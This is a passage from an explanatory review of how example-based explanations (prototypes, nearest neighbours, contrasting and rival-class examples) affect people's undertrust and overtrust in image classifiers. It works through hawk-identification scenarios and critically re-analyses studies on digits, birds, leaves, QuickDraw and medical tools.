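Suppose p is 1, and two edits both raise the network's probability that the hawk is a sharp-shinned hawk. The smaller edit changes the pixels by a total of 10 and raises the probability to 0.5, while the larger changes them by 40 and raises it to 0.9. If λ is 0.01, the loss is 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 for the smaller edit and 0.01 + 0.40 = 0.41 for the larger, so the search selects the smaller. If λ is 0.001, the losses are 0.26 and 0.05, so the search selects the larger.

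Pixel changes too slight for a person to see can change a network's prediction. The birdwatcher might then get two photographs that look identical but have different names, which would teach her nothing about hawks. Edited images can also be unrealistic. Delaney and colleagues cite earlier work in which up to 30% of generated contrasts fell outside the range of real data in some domains. Later methods therefore add terms to the formula. One of these, VLK, pulls the edit towards a prototype of the other class, which is the average of that class's five nearest examples. Another, Revise, considers only images that a generative model can produce.

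### What people draw as a contrast

Delaney and colleagues compared contrasts from four methods (Min-Edit, VLK, Revise and CEM-PN) with contrasts made by people. In the main experiment, 42 computer science students saw 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. The researchers told them the correct digit and the network's answer, and asked them to draw or erase parts of the image to help the program label it correctly. In a small pilot, five other participants did the same with 30 sketches of objects.

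People changed the digits far more than Min-Edit, CEM-PN or VLK did. Revise's edits were even larger than the human ones by total pixel change, but not reliably different by straight-line distance. The half of the students who were told to make the smallest possible changes made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than Min-Edit.

The human edits also produced clearer members of the correct class. To measure certainty, the researchers ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and averaged its confidence in the correct digit. The average was 0.94 for the human edits and at most 0.66 for each of the four methods. In the network's internal representation, the human edits were also the closest to prototypes of the correct class, which the researchers had chosen with MMD-critic. When the network misclassified a sketch of a helicopter as a mushroom, people added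 rotor blades, while the algorithms altered a few pixels.

The researchers averaged all participants' versions of an image before making these comparisons. Averaging cannot exaggerate the size of the edits, because the average drawing is never farther from the original than the individual drawings are on average. But it may well exaggerate how prototypical the drawings were, since individual quirks cancel out.

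If people think of a contrast as a clear member of the other class, an example just across the boundary may be a poor choice, but a prototype may not be better. S3 is a typical sharp-shinned hawk, but it is an adult, and the birdwatcher may dismiss that species because her bird is a different colour. The people who drew rotor blades avoided this problem by keeping the rest of the sketch and adding the feature that separated helicopters from mushrooms.

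A retrieved photograph could do something similar if it showed a young sharp-shinned hawk in the same pose as the input, with the species' squared-off tail clearly visible. To find one, an app might take several nearby examples from the other class and show the one that the network classifies most confidently. This is only a suggestion, because the experiment did not test whether such contrasts help people reject a wrong prediction. Its participants also knew the correct answer, but an app has no way to determine which other class, if any, is correct.

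### When an example does not reflect the network

An ordinary classifier does not look up stored photographs to make a prediction, so its scores would stay the same if the app deleted all ten. Yet showing a row of similar photographs suggests that the network predicted Cooper's hawk because it had seen these birds before. At best, the examples show which photographs the network treats alike, and even that depends on how the app measures similarity.

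Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, proposed three minimal tests of a similarity measure:

- *Model randomization test.* Rank the training examples by similarity to the input, first with the trained network and then with an untrained one that has random internal numbers. If the two rankings are much the same, the measure tells us little about the trained network.
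- *Identical class test.* Check whether the most similar example belongs to the predicted class.
- *Identical subclass test.* Check whether the most similar example belongs to the same subgroup of the class, in cases where the prediction is correct.

The table gives some of their average results. The last two columns show the proportion of inputs for which the most similar example passed.

| Similarity measure | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
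|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, raw input | Failed | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Straight-line distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Cosine of gradients | Passed | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Comparing raw pixels cannot pass the first test because it does not involve the network. The dot product multiplies two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, so it favours examples whose embeddings contain large numbers. In the hawk example, it would pick G3, an adult goshawk, with a value of 51 compared with 29 for C4. The cosine compares only the directions of the two embeddings and would pick C4, but it ranks the adult C1 above the young sharp-shinned hawk S1, although S1 is half as far from the input as C1.

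The best measure in these tests compares gradients. A photograph's gradient describes how the network's error on that photograph would change if each of the network's internal numbers changed slightly. Two photographs count as similar if training on them would push those numbers in the same direction. The gradient depends on the label as well as the picture, which probably helps explain the measure's near-perfect score for finding photographs of the same class.

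In the subclass column, the nearest example by distance in the last hidden layer came from the right subgroup only 63% of the time, so a nearest-neighbour search for the young hawk may still return an adult. A network trained to separate species does not have to separate young birds from adults. However, Hanawa and colleagues created their subgroups by randomly merging existing classes into two larger ones. A merged class can contain things as different as cats and airplanes, so the percentages may not apply to hawks.

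Under the identical class test used by Hanawa and colleagues, an explanation fails if the most similar example comes from a class other than the predicted one. They argue that such an example makes a correct prediction look wrong and that users will start to ignore the model, which can lead to undertrust. Their tests did not involve users, and the argument covers only correct predictions. When the prediction is wrong, an example from another class may be the best warning available. An app that shows only examples from the predicted class will always pass the test, but it removes that warning.

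Contrasting examples can also mislead. A birdwatcher who sees G1 beside her photograph would naturally assume that goshawk was a close second, when its score was only 0.03. An image can be close in the embedding even when its class has a low score, because distance weights all directions equally, while the score for a class depends more on some directions than on others. Choosing the contrasting class by its score, as Nguyen and colleagues do, avoids this misunderstanding, though the picture still does not show which feature of the bird the network relied on.

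### Adjusting for the remaining differences

Even the best available example differs from the input, and the user has to guess how much the differences matter. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method of estate agents, who estimate a house's price from recent sales of similar houses and adjust each price for the differences. The system starts from a similar house and changes one attribute at a time until it matches the house in question, showing how the AI's estimate changes at each step. In one example, reducing the living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet lowered the estimate by $76,800, and improving the condition by one grade then raised it by $2,800.

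The steps follow the model's own predictions, which may not change at a constant rate. Zhang and colleagues chose the steps by balancing faithfulness to the model against ease of reading. They favoured changing few attributes at once, changing each only once, avoiding reversals and keeping the steps even.

In an experiment with 330 people, participants who saw these adjustments estimated house prices and salaries more accurately than those who saw unadjusted examples or simpler adjustments. Two examples led to better estimates than one, but four led to worse estimates than three. In separate interviews, one property professional objected that the intermediate houses were hypothetical and had no market prices.

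All of these tasks were regression tasks, in which the model predicts a number rather than a class. Participants gave their own estimates rather than accepting or rejecting a predicted class, so the experiment did not measure undertrust or overtrust as rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method could be adapted to classification by tracking the probability of a class instead of a price. An app could then start from a stored example and show how each difference changed the probability of Cooper's hawk.

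That would be easier for Yang and colleagues' measured leaves than for photographs, whose embeddings have no named attributes to change. Zhang and colleagues intend the method for carefully comparing many attributes, not for images that people can match at a glance. The method also assumes that someone has already selected the examples, so it cannot correct a selection that leaves out the right species.

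## Typical class examples and their effects on trust

If an app shows the prototype C3, an adult, for every Cooper's hawk, the birdwatcher with the young hawk sees the correct name beside a picture of a bird that looks quite unlike hers.

### Why typical examples might cause undertrust

A birdwatcher who sees that her bird looks different from the typical examples of its class is likely to think the classifier named it wrongly, even though the difference shows only that her bird is unusual for that class.

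A row of typical adults could mislead her even more, because it suggests that all Cooper's hawks look alike. To accept an unusual member of a class, a person has to know how much its members vary. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, illustrate this with handwritten numerals. Anyone who grew up with Arabic numerals knows that a 2 can have a loop and still be a 2. They also know that an 8, which has a similar loop, is a different number because its upper loop is closed. People who don't know Kannada, a language of the Indian state of Karnataka, can't tell whether an extra stroke in a handwritten Kannada numeral matters, even when they compare it with a printed one. Likewise, a beginner can't tell from a picture of a typical adult whether a brown hawk could also be a Cooper's hawk.

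If this argument is right, the effect should depend on expertise. An experienced birdwatcher knows that young Cooper's hawks are brown, so she won't expect her bird to look like the adult in a picture. A beginner has little besides the pictures to judge by, and beginners are also the people most likely to need the app.

Typical examples also give no reason for ruling out other classes. *EUCA* cites Miller's review of work in philosophy, psychology and social science, which describes explanations as contrastive. Someone who asks why the app labelled a bird "Cooper's hawk" usually wants to know why it didn't choose another species. The birdwatcher suspected a sharp-shinned hawk from the start, and a row of Cooper's hawks gives her no reason to change her mind. She may therefore reject a correct name. But the same omission could lead a user with no other species in mind to accept a wrong name,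 since nothing on the screen would suggest an alternative. The omission should therefore cause undertrust only among people who already have another answer in mind.

### Evidence on rejected correct predictions

A direct test would show people correct predictions about unusual inputs. One group would also see prototypes of the predicted class, another group would see no examples, and the experimenter would count how often each group rejected the predictions.

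The leaf experiment by Yang and colleagues counted how often participants rejected correct recommendations. They worked with photographs of example leaves, with "rose charts", which show each leaf's measured features as petals, and with no examples. Photographs reduced undertrust by 0.41 standard deviations compared with no examples (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.58). The effect of rose charts on undertrust was inconclusive. Both photographs and rose charts reduced overtrust.

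So examples can make people less likely to reject a correct prediction, whereas the undertrust hypothesis is that typical examples make them more likely to. However, the participants did not see typical examples, because the Escape Routes algorithm keeps only examples that lie on a route to another class. In the hawk collection, it dropped all three adult Cooper's hawks. Participants also learned after every decision whether the classifier had been correct. Across 27 leaves per display, they could learn from that feedback how much each species varies, which a beginner with a single photograph doesn't know.

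Ford and Keane's own experiment shows how much that knowledge matters. They asked 96 native English speakers to judge a neural network's classifications of handwritten Arabic and Kannada numerals. Before each set, participants saw the average image of every numeral with its label, in effect a prototype of each class. They then rated 21 classifications, 12 of them correct, from 1 to 5 for correctness. Each classification appeared with the input's three nearest neighbours. The researchers matched the two sets of images for visual similarity, so the Kannada numerals were not messier than the Arabic ones.

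| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications recognised as correct | nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of correct classifications | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong classifications | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average time on correct classifications | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Average time on wrong classifications | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

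A rating of 4 or 5 counted as recognising a classification as correct, and a rating of 1 or 2 as recognising it as wrong. If we count failing to recognise a correct classification as undertrust, and failing to recognise a wrong one as overtrust, the undertrust rate rises from under 1% with Arabic numerals to 10% with Kannada numerals, and the overtrust rate rises from 23% to 57%. These rates only roughly match *u* and *o*, because participants gave ratings and could choose the middle of the scale. Calculated from these rates, d′ falls from about 3.4 to 1.1, while *c* moves only from about −1.0 to −0.7. Participants were nearly as ready to accept classifications of Kannada numerals as of Arabic ones, but much worse at telling which were correct.

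People who don't know a class reject more correct predictions, as the hypothesis requires, but they also accept far more wrong ones. Ford and Keane suggest that explanations for non-experts should include information about how a class varies. Their experiment can't show whether the examples contributed to either error, because every participant saw examples.

None of these experiments directly tests whether typical examples cause undertrust. Yang and colleagues measured undertrust but showed examples from both the predicted class and rival classes, and Ford and Keane had no group without examples.

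### The QuickDraw experiment

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook ran a much larger experiment that did compare normative with comparative explanations. On the site QuickDraw, a user draws a particular object, such as an avocado, and a neural network tries to guess what it is. The researchers added explanations to the site for 1,150 users, using example drawings selected automatically from the network's training data. The normative version showed drawings of the intended object, like the avocados that Microsoft reproduces, and the comparative version showed similar drawings of other things.

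The published results concern users' opinions after the network failed to recognise their drawing. Users who received normative explanations felt they understood the system better and rated its capability more highly. Comparative explanations did not always improve users' opinions. The researchers suggest that the examples sometimes exposed the algorithm's limitations and may have surprised people.

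At first sight, this is evidence against the undertrust hypothesis, because typical examples improved people's opinion of a network that had just failed in front of them. Their opinion may have improved because they compared their own drawing with the typical avocados and decided that they had drawn a poor one, which would make the failure partly their fault and the network look more reasonable. A birdwatcher could similarly decide that her hawk is an odd one, but she has no reason to blame herself for its colour and could just as easily blame the classifier.

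The experiment also measured users' perceptions of the network, not their reliance on it. Users knew what they had drawn, so they didn't have to decide whether to accept a correct guess or reject a wrong one. Someone may be impressed by a recogniser and still ignore its next answer, just as participants in the hotel-review experiment changed how they used advice without changing their trust ratings.

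The result is also harder to apply to a decision aid because QuickDraw has a record of what the user meant to draw. When the network fails to recognise an avocado, the site can still show avocados. If the bird app mistakes a sharp-shinned hawk for a Cooper's hawk, it has no record of the correct class and can only show examples of the class it predicted, Cooper's hawks. After an error, its normative explanation would therefore support the wrong answer instead of revealing the right one, as QuickDraw's does. The two systems would show the same kind of example only when the prediction is correct, but the reported gains in perceived understanding and capability came after failures.

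People can also feel that they understand a system without being able to predict what it will do. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* tested 64 people's ability to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a new photograph. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar training photographs with the network's results. The network had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three and reported an animal that wasn't there in three. Participants who saw no saliency maps predicted correctly 55.1% of the time, and those who saw maps did so 60.7% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible answers would average 50%, so even a dozen similar photographs with the network's results gave people little ability to predict the next one. QuickDraw users judged drawings rather than photographs, so their sense of understanding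 may have been more accurate, but their ratings cannot show whether it was.

### Close neighbours and wrong predictions

When the prediction is wrong, showing similar examples can cause overtrust. If the app mistakes a sharp-shinned hawk for a Cooper's hawk and shows the Cooper's hawks most similar to it, the resemblance may convince the birdwatcher that the prediction is correct.

Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, studied how examples affect people's judgements of a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They paired the network with a simpler program that classifies by nearest neighbours, using the network's feature weights to find the training digits most similar to the input. Participants judged whether the network's classifications were correct, either with or without seeing three of these neighbours.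 The examples affected only how people perceived errors. People who saw the examples judged wrong classifications to be more correct than people who did not, although they still recognised these classifications as wrong.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), a companion paper, reports the same result in two experiments with 349 people. Higher ratings do not necessarily change people's decisions. People still recognised the wrong classifications as wrong, so most would presumably have rejected them, with or without examples, if they had been asked to accept or reject each one.

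The participants may also have meant that the mistake was understandable, rather than that the answer was right. Networks often misclassify digits that are hard to read, such as a 4 nearly closed at the top. After seeing three similar-looking 9s, a person might give a point for an understandable mistake while knowing that the digit is a 4. The examples did not make people trust a faulty classifier in general, since participants in both experiments trusted the classifier less as its error rate rose above 4%.

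The result for correct classifications is also relevant to undertrust. The researchers did not find that the examples lowered people's ratings of these classifications, so close neighbours do not seem to make people doubt correct classifications of familiar digits. The result is weaker evidence about prototypes, or about classes that people don't know.

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, asked people to make decisions as well as give ratings. In one study, 659 people each identified one handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people each judged whether one review was good, average or bad. Participants saw the digit or review with the network's answer, and either no explanation or one of three kinds. The kind the paper calls inductive showed the three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. The other two kinds either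 highlighted parts of the input or gave reasons for the answer.

The researchers also separated inputs the network was certain about from those it was uncertain about, judging by how much its answers varied when random parts of the network were switched off. The table shows how the neighbours affected the odds that a person agreed with the network, calculated from the published regression results.

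| | Odds of agreeing, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Digits, network certain | 3.8 times as high |
| Digits, network uncertain | 3.7 times as high |
| Reviews, network certain | 1.1 times as high (not significant) |
| Reviews, network uncertain | 2.8 times as high |

Odds are the chance of agreeing divided by the chance of not agreeing. If half of the participants would agree with the network when shown no examples, multiplying the odds by 3.8 raises that share to 79%. Cau and colleagues conclude that the neighbours persuaded people consistently in both studies, but for reviews the effect appeared only when the network was uncertain.

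They also conclude that the neighbours had this effect whether the network was right or wrong. In signal-detection terms, that would mean people became more willing to follow the network, which increases overtrust and reduces undertrust. But their statistical model estimates a single effect on agreement for correct and wrong answers together, so it can't show whether people also became better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

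In a further analysis of the digits, when the network was certain but wrong, the neighbours cut the odds that a person gave the right answer to about an eighth of what they were without examples. If half would have been right without examples, only 11% would have been right with them. The researchers report no significant harm of this kind when the network was correct. The neighbours therefore did the most harm when nothing else about the network's behaviour would have warned people of an error.

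The study's design makes that number less reliable than it looks. Cau and colleagues chose 24 digits and assigned eight to each kind of explanation, so people who saw neighbours judged different digits from people who saw highlighting. Participants without an explanation judged digits drawn from all 24. The network's answer was both certain and wrong for only two of the digits shown with neighbours. If those two happened to look very much like the digits the network named, people might have made the same mistakes without neighbours. The study has hundreds of participants, but adding more would not solve this problem because it comes from having so few images.

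Participants ranked the digit itself as most helpful. They ranked the network's answer above the explanation when the answer was right, and below it when the answer was wrong. People may have turned to the explanation when they doubted the answer. This was a poor check for those who saw neighbours, because all three neighbours came from the predicted class. They could therefore make a wrong answer seem right, and they never included an example of the correct class when the network was wrong.

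A study by Buçinca and co-authors, as described by Cau and colleagues, had more favourable results for examples. People made decisions about nutrition with an AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, they answered correctly more often with example-based explanations than with explanations that stated general rules. This comparison does not show whether examples are safer than no explanation.

### Examples in medical decisions

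In medicine, users have more expertise and errors do more harm. Ford and Keane imagine a classifier that finds a tumour in an MRI scan and justifies the diagnosis by showing earlier scans that received the same one. If those scans show typical tumours and the new tumour is unusual, a student doctor may doubt a correct diagnosis. A consultant who has seen many unusual tumours may interpret the scans quite differently.

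Experts' trust can still depend on their first impressions of a system, however. Ford and Keane review earlier work in which domain experts who first saw a system make errors trusted it less than those who first saw it succeed. The order did not affect novices, but they overestimated the system's accuracy even after seeing many errors. Ford and Keane also review a study in which explanations increased trust among experts but not among non-experts. A doctor and a patient could therefore react differently to the same row of examples, so researchers should not assume that results from one apply to the other.

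Cau and colleagues also cite an experiment by Van der Waa and co-authors on advice for people managing their own diabetes. Example-based and rule-based explanations were both more persuasive than no explanation. Examples were slightly more persuasive than rules, but the difference was not significant. As with digits, more persuasive explanations help only when the advice is good.

*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes an interface for electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. It shows a recording's nearest neighbours and a summary of them, and lets the user edit the recording to see how the output changes. Editing could help with unusual cases. If a doctor removes the odd feature and the diagnosis stays the same, the network probably didn't rely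 on that feature.

In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues address reliance on wrong outputs by giving health professionals interactive examples while they get to know a system. This changes both when people see examples and which ones they see. A doctor who has already explored how a class varies has less need to infer that variation from three pictures while deciding about a patient. The birdwatcher's app could do the same by showing her young and adult hawks before she takes any photographs.

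### Prototypes against close neighbours

The arguments and experiments so far suggest that prototypes tend to cause undertrust and close neighbours overtrust. This is an inference, because Kenny et al. and Cau et al. both compared showing neighbours with showing no examples, not with showing prototypes.

A simple model shows why the inference is plausible. Suppose the birdwatcher accepts a name whenever the example looks enough like her bird, meaning the two are less than 3 apart in the two-number embedding used for the ten stored photographs. The classifier labels all four birds below as Cooper's hawks. One display shows the prototype, C3, and the other shows the stored Cooper's hawk nearest to the bird being classified.

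| Bird photographed | Embedding | Distance to the prototype | Distance to the nearest neighbour | Prototype display | Neighbour display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Cooper's hawk | (0, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Follows correct name | Follows correct name |
| Young Cooper's hawk | (5, 3) | 4.12 | 1.00 | Rejects correct name | Follows correct name |
| Young sharp-shinned hawk | (4, 4) | 3.61 | 1.00 | Rejects wrong name | Follows wrong name |
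| Adult sharp-shinned hawk | (2, 2) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Follows wrong name | Follows wrong name |

The neighbour display doesn't help her tell correct names from wrong ones. It shows the most similar Cooper's hawk in the collection, which is always close enough to convince her, so she accepts every name and never undertrusts the classifier. With the prototype, she rejects the correct name for the young Cooper's hawk, which is the undertrust that the hypothesis predicts. But she also rejects the wrong name for the young sharp-shinned hawk. She rejects both names because neither bird looks like an adult Cooper's hawk.

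Rejecting the classifier's answer when a bird looks unlike the prototype may therefore be sensible if the classifier makes most of its mistakes on unusual birds. Suppose it names 80 of 100 birds correctly. Twenty of the correctly named birds look unlike the prototype, as do 16 of the 20 misnamed ones. A user who rejects the answer for every bird that looks unlike the prototype has an undertrust rate of 25% and an overtrust rate of 20%, and makes the right decision 76% of the time. A user who sees the neighbour display and accepts every answer has an undertrust rate of zero and an overtrust rate of 100%, but makes the right decision 80% of the time.

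The prototype user does worse here because 20 of the 36 unusual birds have correct names. Rejecting them all helps only if the classifier is wrong about more than half of them. If only 10 of the correctly named birds looked unusual, with everything else the same, she would be right 86% of the time. Before choosing a display, a designer could check this by measuring the classifier's accuracy on inputs far from the prototypes.

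In the model, the example's similarity to the input also matters more than whether it is called a "prototype" or a "neighbour". If the collection did not contain C4, the nearest Cooper's hawk to the young bird would be C3, and the two displays would be identical. A rare class with few stored photographs could therefore cause undertrust even when the app shows the nearest neighbours. Adding C4 as a second prototype would prevent the undertrust by giving the birdwatcher a picture that matches her bird, but it would also make the wrong name for the young sharp-shinned hawk more believable.

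Real users do not follow such a simple rule. With familiar digits, Ford and Keane's participants recognised 77% of the wrong classifications as wrong even though they saw the nearest neighbours, because they could read the digits for themselves. The rule fits beginners better. With Kannada numerals, participants recognised only 43% of the wrong classifications, yet they rated the examples shown with wrong classifications 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. A neighbour that is close in the network's embedding also may not look similar to a person.

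People may also respond to the presence of examples without comparing them carefully. If so, prototypes could make people more likely to accept both correct and wrong labels, as the higher capability ratings on QuickDraw might suggest. Herchenbach and co-authors propose combining prototypes with similar examples from inside and outside the class. Ford and Keane note that no user data supports this proposal and advise caution about showing people so many kinds of example at once.

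An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by showing every group the same inputs, some typical and some unusual, with correct and wrong predictions for both. One group would see prototypes, another close neighbours and a third no examples. If the undertrust hypothesis is right, the prototype group should reject more correct predictions than the group without examples, mainly when the input is unusual. If prototypes act as a general sign of competence, the prototype group should accept more predictions of every kind, including correct predictions about unusual inputs.

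## Comparative examples and their effects on trust

Images of Cooper's hawks can show the birdwatcher that her bird resembles a Cooper's hawk, but not that it resembles a sharp-shinned hawk just as closely. According to the hypothesis that comparisons curb overtrust, seeing the second resemblance gives her a reason to doubt the prediction.

### How a rival example creates doubt

Suppose the app shows two stored photographs beside her own, the nearest Cooper's hawk and the nearest sharp-shinned hawk. She accepts the label "Cooper's hawk" only if the stored Cooper's hawk is at least 1 unit closer to her photograph in the two-number embedding than the stored sharp-shinned hawk is. The classifier labels all five birds below as Cooper's hawks.

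| Bird photographed | Embedding | Distance to nearest Cooper's hawk | Distance to nearest sharp-shinned hawk | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Cooper's hawk | (0, 2) | 1.00 | 5.00 | Follows correct name |
| Young Cooper's hawk | (5, 3) | 1.00 | 2.24 | Follows correct name |
| Another young Cooper's hawk | (5, 4) | 1.41 | 1.41 | Rejects correct name |
| Young sharp-shinned hawk | (4, 4) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Rejects wrong name |
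| Adult sharp-shinned hawk | (2, 2) | 1.00 | 3.61 | Follows wrong name |

The app's prediction for the young sharp-shinned hawk is wrong. She accepted the prediction when the app showed her only C4, the stored young Cooper's hawk. Now she also sees S1, the stored young sharp-shinned hawk, which matches her bird equally well, and she rejects it, as the hypothesis predicts.

The prediction for the young Cooper's hawk at (5, 4) is correct. The app shows the same two photographs, C4 and S1, and again they match equally well. She rejects this prediction too, because nothing on the screen distinguishes this case from the previous one.

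A tie makes a prediction doubtful, but the prediction can still be more likely right than wrong. If the classifier is right in 70% of ties, a birdwatcher who rejects its prediction in every tie makes the right decision in only 30% of them.

The contrast doesn't help with the adult sharp-shinned hawk. The nearest sharp-shinned hawk in the collection, S1, is a young bird that looks less like her adult than the stored Cooper's hawks do, so seeing it makes the wrong name more convincing. If the screen had shown only the nearest Cooper's hawk, she would have followed all five names. The contrast leads her to reject one of the two wrong names, but also one of the three correct ones.

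The app also has to show the right alternative species. Nguyen and colleagues found that one of their bird classifiers ranked the correct species first 85.86% of the time, in the top two 93.10% of the time and in the top five 97.48% of the time. When the top prediction is wrong, the correct species would therefore be on the screen about 51% of the time if the app showed the top two species, and about 82% of the time if it showed the top five.

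| Number of most probable species shown | Wrong predictions with the correct species on the screen |
|---|---|
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 10 | 90% |

When the prediction is wrong, the first rival is the correct species more often than the next eight combined. When the prediction is correct, every rival is wrong and can only distract. If each rival had a 5% chance of seeming a better match than the predicted species, showing one would make the birdwatcher reject 5% of correct names, and showing four would make her reject 19%. The real increase is probably smaller, since less probable species tend to look less like the bird. But each added rival helps her catch fewer errors than the one before it and gives her another chance to doubt a correct name.

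### The bird study

Nguyen and colleagues tested their probable-class neighbours on 60 lay people from their own institution. A robot called Sam named the bird in a photograph, and participants answered yes or no to whether the bird belonged to that species. One group saw the five nearest examples from the predicted class. The other group saw one example from each of the five most probable classes, including the predicted one.

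Each participant judged 30 photographs, drawn at random from 300 that the researchers' best classifier had classified correctly and 300 that it had classified wrongly. The table gives the undertrust and overtrust rates, with *d′* and *c* calculated from them.

| | Five examples from one class | One example from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Judgements of correct predictions | 465 | 406 |
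| Judgements of wrong predictions | 525 | 404 |
| Undertrust rate | 9.0% | 20.2% |
| Overtrust rate | 77.7% | 50.7% |
| Right decisions overall | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Willingness to follow (*c*) | −1.05 | −0.43 |

The paper's appendix gives the group sizes as 35 and 25, but only 33 and 27 fit the number of judgements.

People who saw comparative examples accepted 27 fewer of every 100 wrong labels, which is the best support for the overtrust hypothesis. Judging by the spread among participants, the 95% interval for that difference is about 19 to 35 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They also rejected 11 more of every 100 correct labels, with an interval of about 5 to 17 points. Nguyen and colleagues explain both effects by saying that people with more contrasting evidence doubt the classifier more often, whether or not it is right.

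The ten-point gain in correct decisions overstates the benefit. By chance, 53% of the predictions shown to the one-class group were wrong, compared with 50% in the other group, and people made more mistakes on wrong predictions. If exactly half had been wrong in both groups, the same error rates would have given 56.6% correct decisions in the one-class group and 64.5% in the other, a gain of about eight points.

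Around half of those eight points come from greater caution alone. If the one-class group had kept their *d′* of 0.58 but become as cautious as the other group, they would have made the right decision 60.4% of the time. The rest comes from better discrimination, but that improvement is less certain. By a rough calculation from the published spreads, the change in *c* is several times its standard error, while the change in *d′* is less than twice its standard error.

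The error rates are close to those of the invented designs A and B, and they lead to the same reversal when the classifier is accurate. The study's classifier was right on 88.59% of the full set of test photographs. At that accuracy, people would make the right decision 83.2% of the time with the one-class display and 76.3% of the time with the five-class display. Someone who accepted every name the classifier gave would be right 88.6% of the time. The five-class display leads to better decisions than the one-class display only if the classifier's accuracy is below about 71%.

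Nguyen and colleagues also trained weaker classifiers, one of which identified 62.98% of the birds correctly. If people made errors at the same rates with this classifier, they would decide correctly 65.6% of the time with the one-class display and 68.5% with the five-class display. Both results would be better than accepting every name the classifier gave. The researchers did not test whether people would respond to the weaker classifier's examples in the same way.

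Showing rival classes can also be worthwhile with an accurate classifier if accepting a wrong label does enough harm. With the 88.59% classifier, the five-class display is better if accepting a wrong label is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Accepting a wrong label clearly passes that threshold for someone picking mushrooms to eat, but probably not for someone naming birds for pleasure.

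The experiment can't show that the rivals caused the whole difference, because the researchers replaced four pictures of the predicted species with pictures of four rivals. People may have followed fewer names partly because they saw less evidence for each one. A third group shown only one picture of the predicted species would have separated the two explanations. No group judged the birds without examples, so we also don't know whether five-class examples reduce overtrust compared with showing only a name.

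It is also unclear whether participants saw the classifier's confidence scores. According to the appendix, the researchers hid the scores to avoid biasing participants, but its sample screens show them. On one, Sam names a bird "with 17% confidence". If participants saw the scores, some may have rejected names because of a low number. Both groups' sample screens have scores, so this would not obviously favour one display, but rivals might have a stronger effect on people who already know that the classifier is unsure.

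The high overtrust rate with one-class examples, at least, agrees with earlier work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Taesiri and co-authors in which people shown examples from only the predicted class accepted 81.5% of wrong predictions on the same set of bird photographs.

The improvement from adding rivals needs its own replication. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) also has people judge whether a classifier is right from an image and a few examples, but it varies how the neighbours are chosen. Its method picks ones that represent the predicted class better, even though they are farther from the input than ordinary nearest neighbours. The study could therefore be better evidence about typical examples than about rivals.

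### The leaf study

The leaf experiment by Yang and colleagues was more encouraging, because both errors fell. Each of the 33 participants used eight displays: three layouts of examples and one display without examples, once with photographs and once with rose charts. They used the photographs and the rose charts two to five days apart. With 27 leaves per display, this gave 7,128 decisions to analyse.

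The researchers report the differences as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Overtrust | Undertrust |
|---|---|---|
| Examples against no examples | −1.01 (−1.66 to −0.42) | −0.41 (−0.58 to −0.22), photographs only |
| Photographs against rose charts | −1.63 (−1.88 to −1.40) | −1.13 (−1.33 to −0.90) |

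Negative values mean fewer errors, and the ranges are 95% intervals. The researchers give the overtrust figure for examples versus no examples as an illustration and do not state which display it belongs to. Counting errors as a share of all 27 leaves does not distort the effect sizes, because every display came with seven wrong recommendations. That small number may help explain why the interval for overtrust is so wide.

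Undertrust and overtrust both fell when people saw photographs, so the photographs must have helped them tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. In the bird study, by contrast, people who saw rival examples also became much more cautious, and undertrust rose.

The two experiments made different comparisons, however. The bird study compared examples from one class with examples from several, while the leaf study compared examples from several classes with no examples. Without examples, participants had only the name, the picture or chart of the leaf, and what they remembered from a training session that showed one leaf of each species. Almost any relevant picture could have helped them. The displays also mixed leaves from the predicted species with leaves from other species, so the experiment can't show which group of leaves reduced overtrust. To isolate the effect of the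 contrast, the experiment would have needed to show some participants the same display without the other species.

The feedback after every decision doesn't by itself explain the difference between the displays, because participants also received it when they saw no examples. But it may have made the examples more useful, and the birdwatcher's app can't give her such feedback.

Some evidence suggests that people recognised errors before they received feedback. They could adjust their trust in the classifier at any time using an on-screen "trust meter". With photographs, but not with rose charts, they tended to lower their trust when a recommendation was wrong, before they learned that it was. They could still have been recognising these errors from what they had learned through feedback on earlier leaves.

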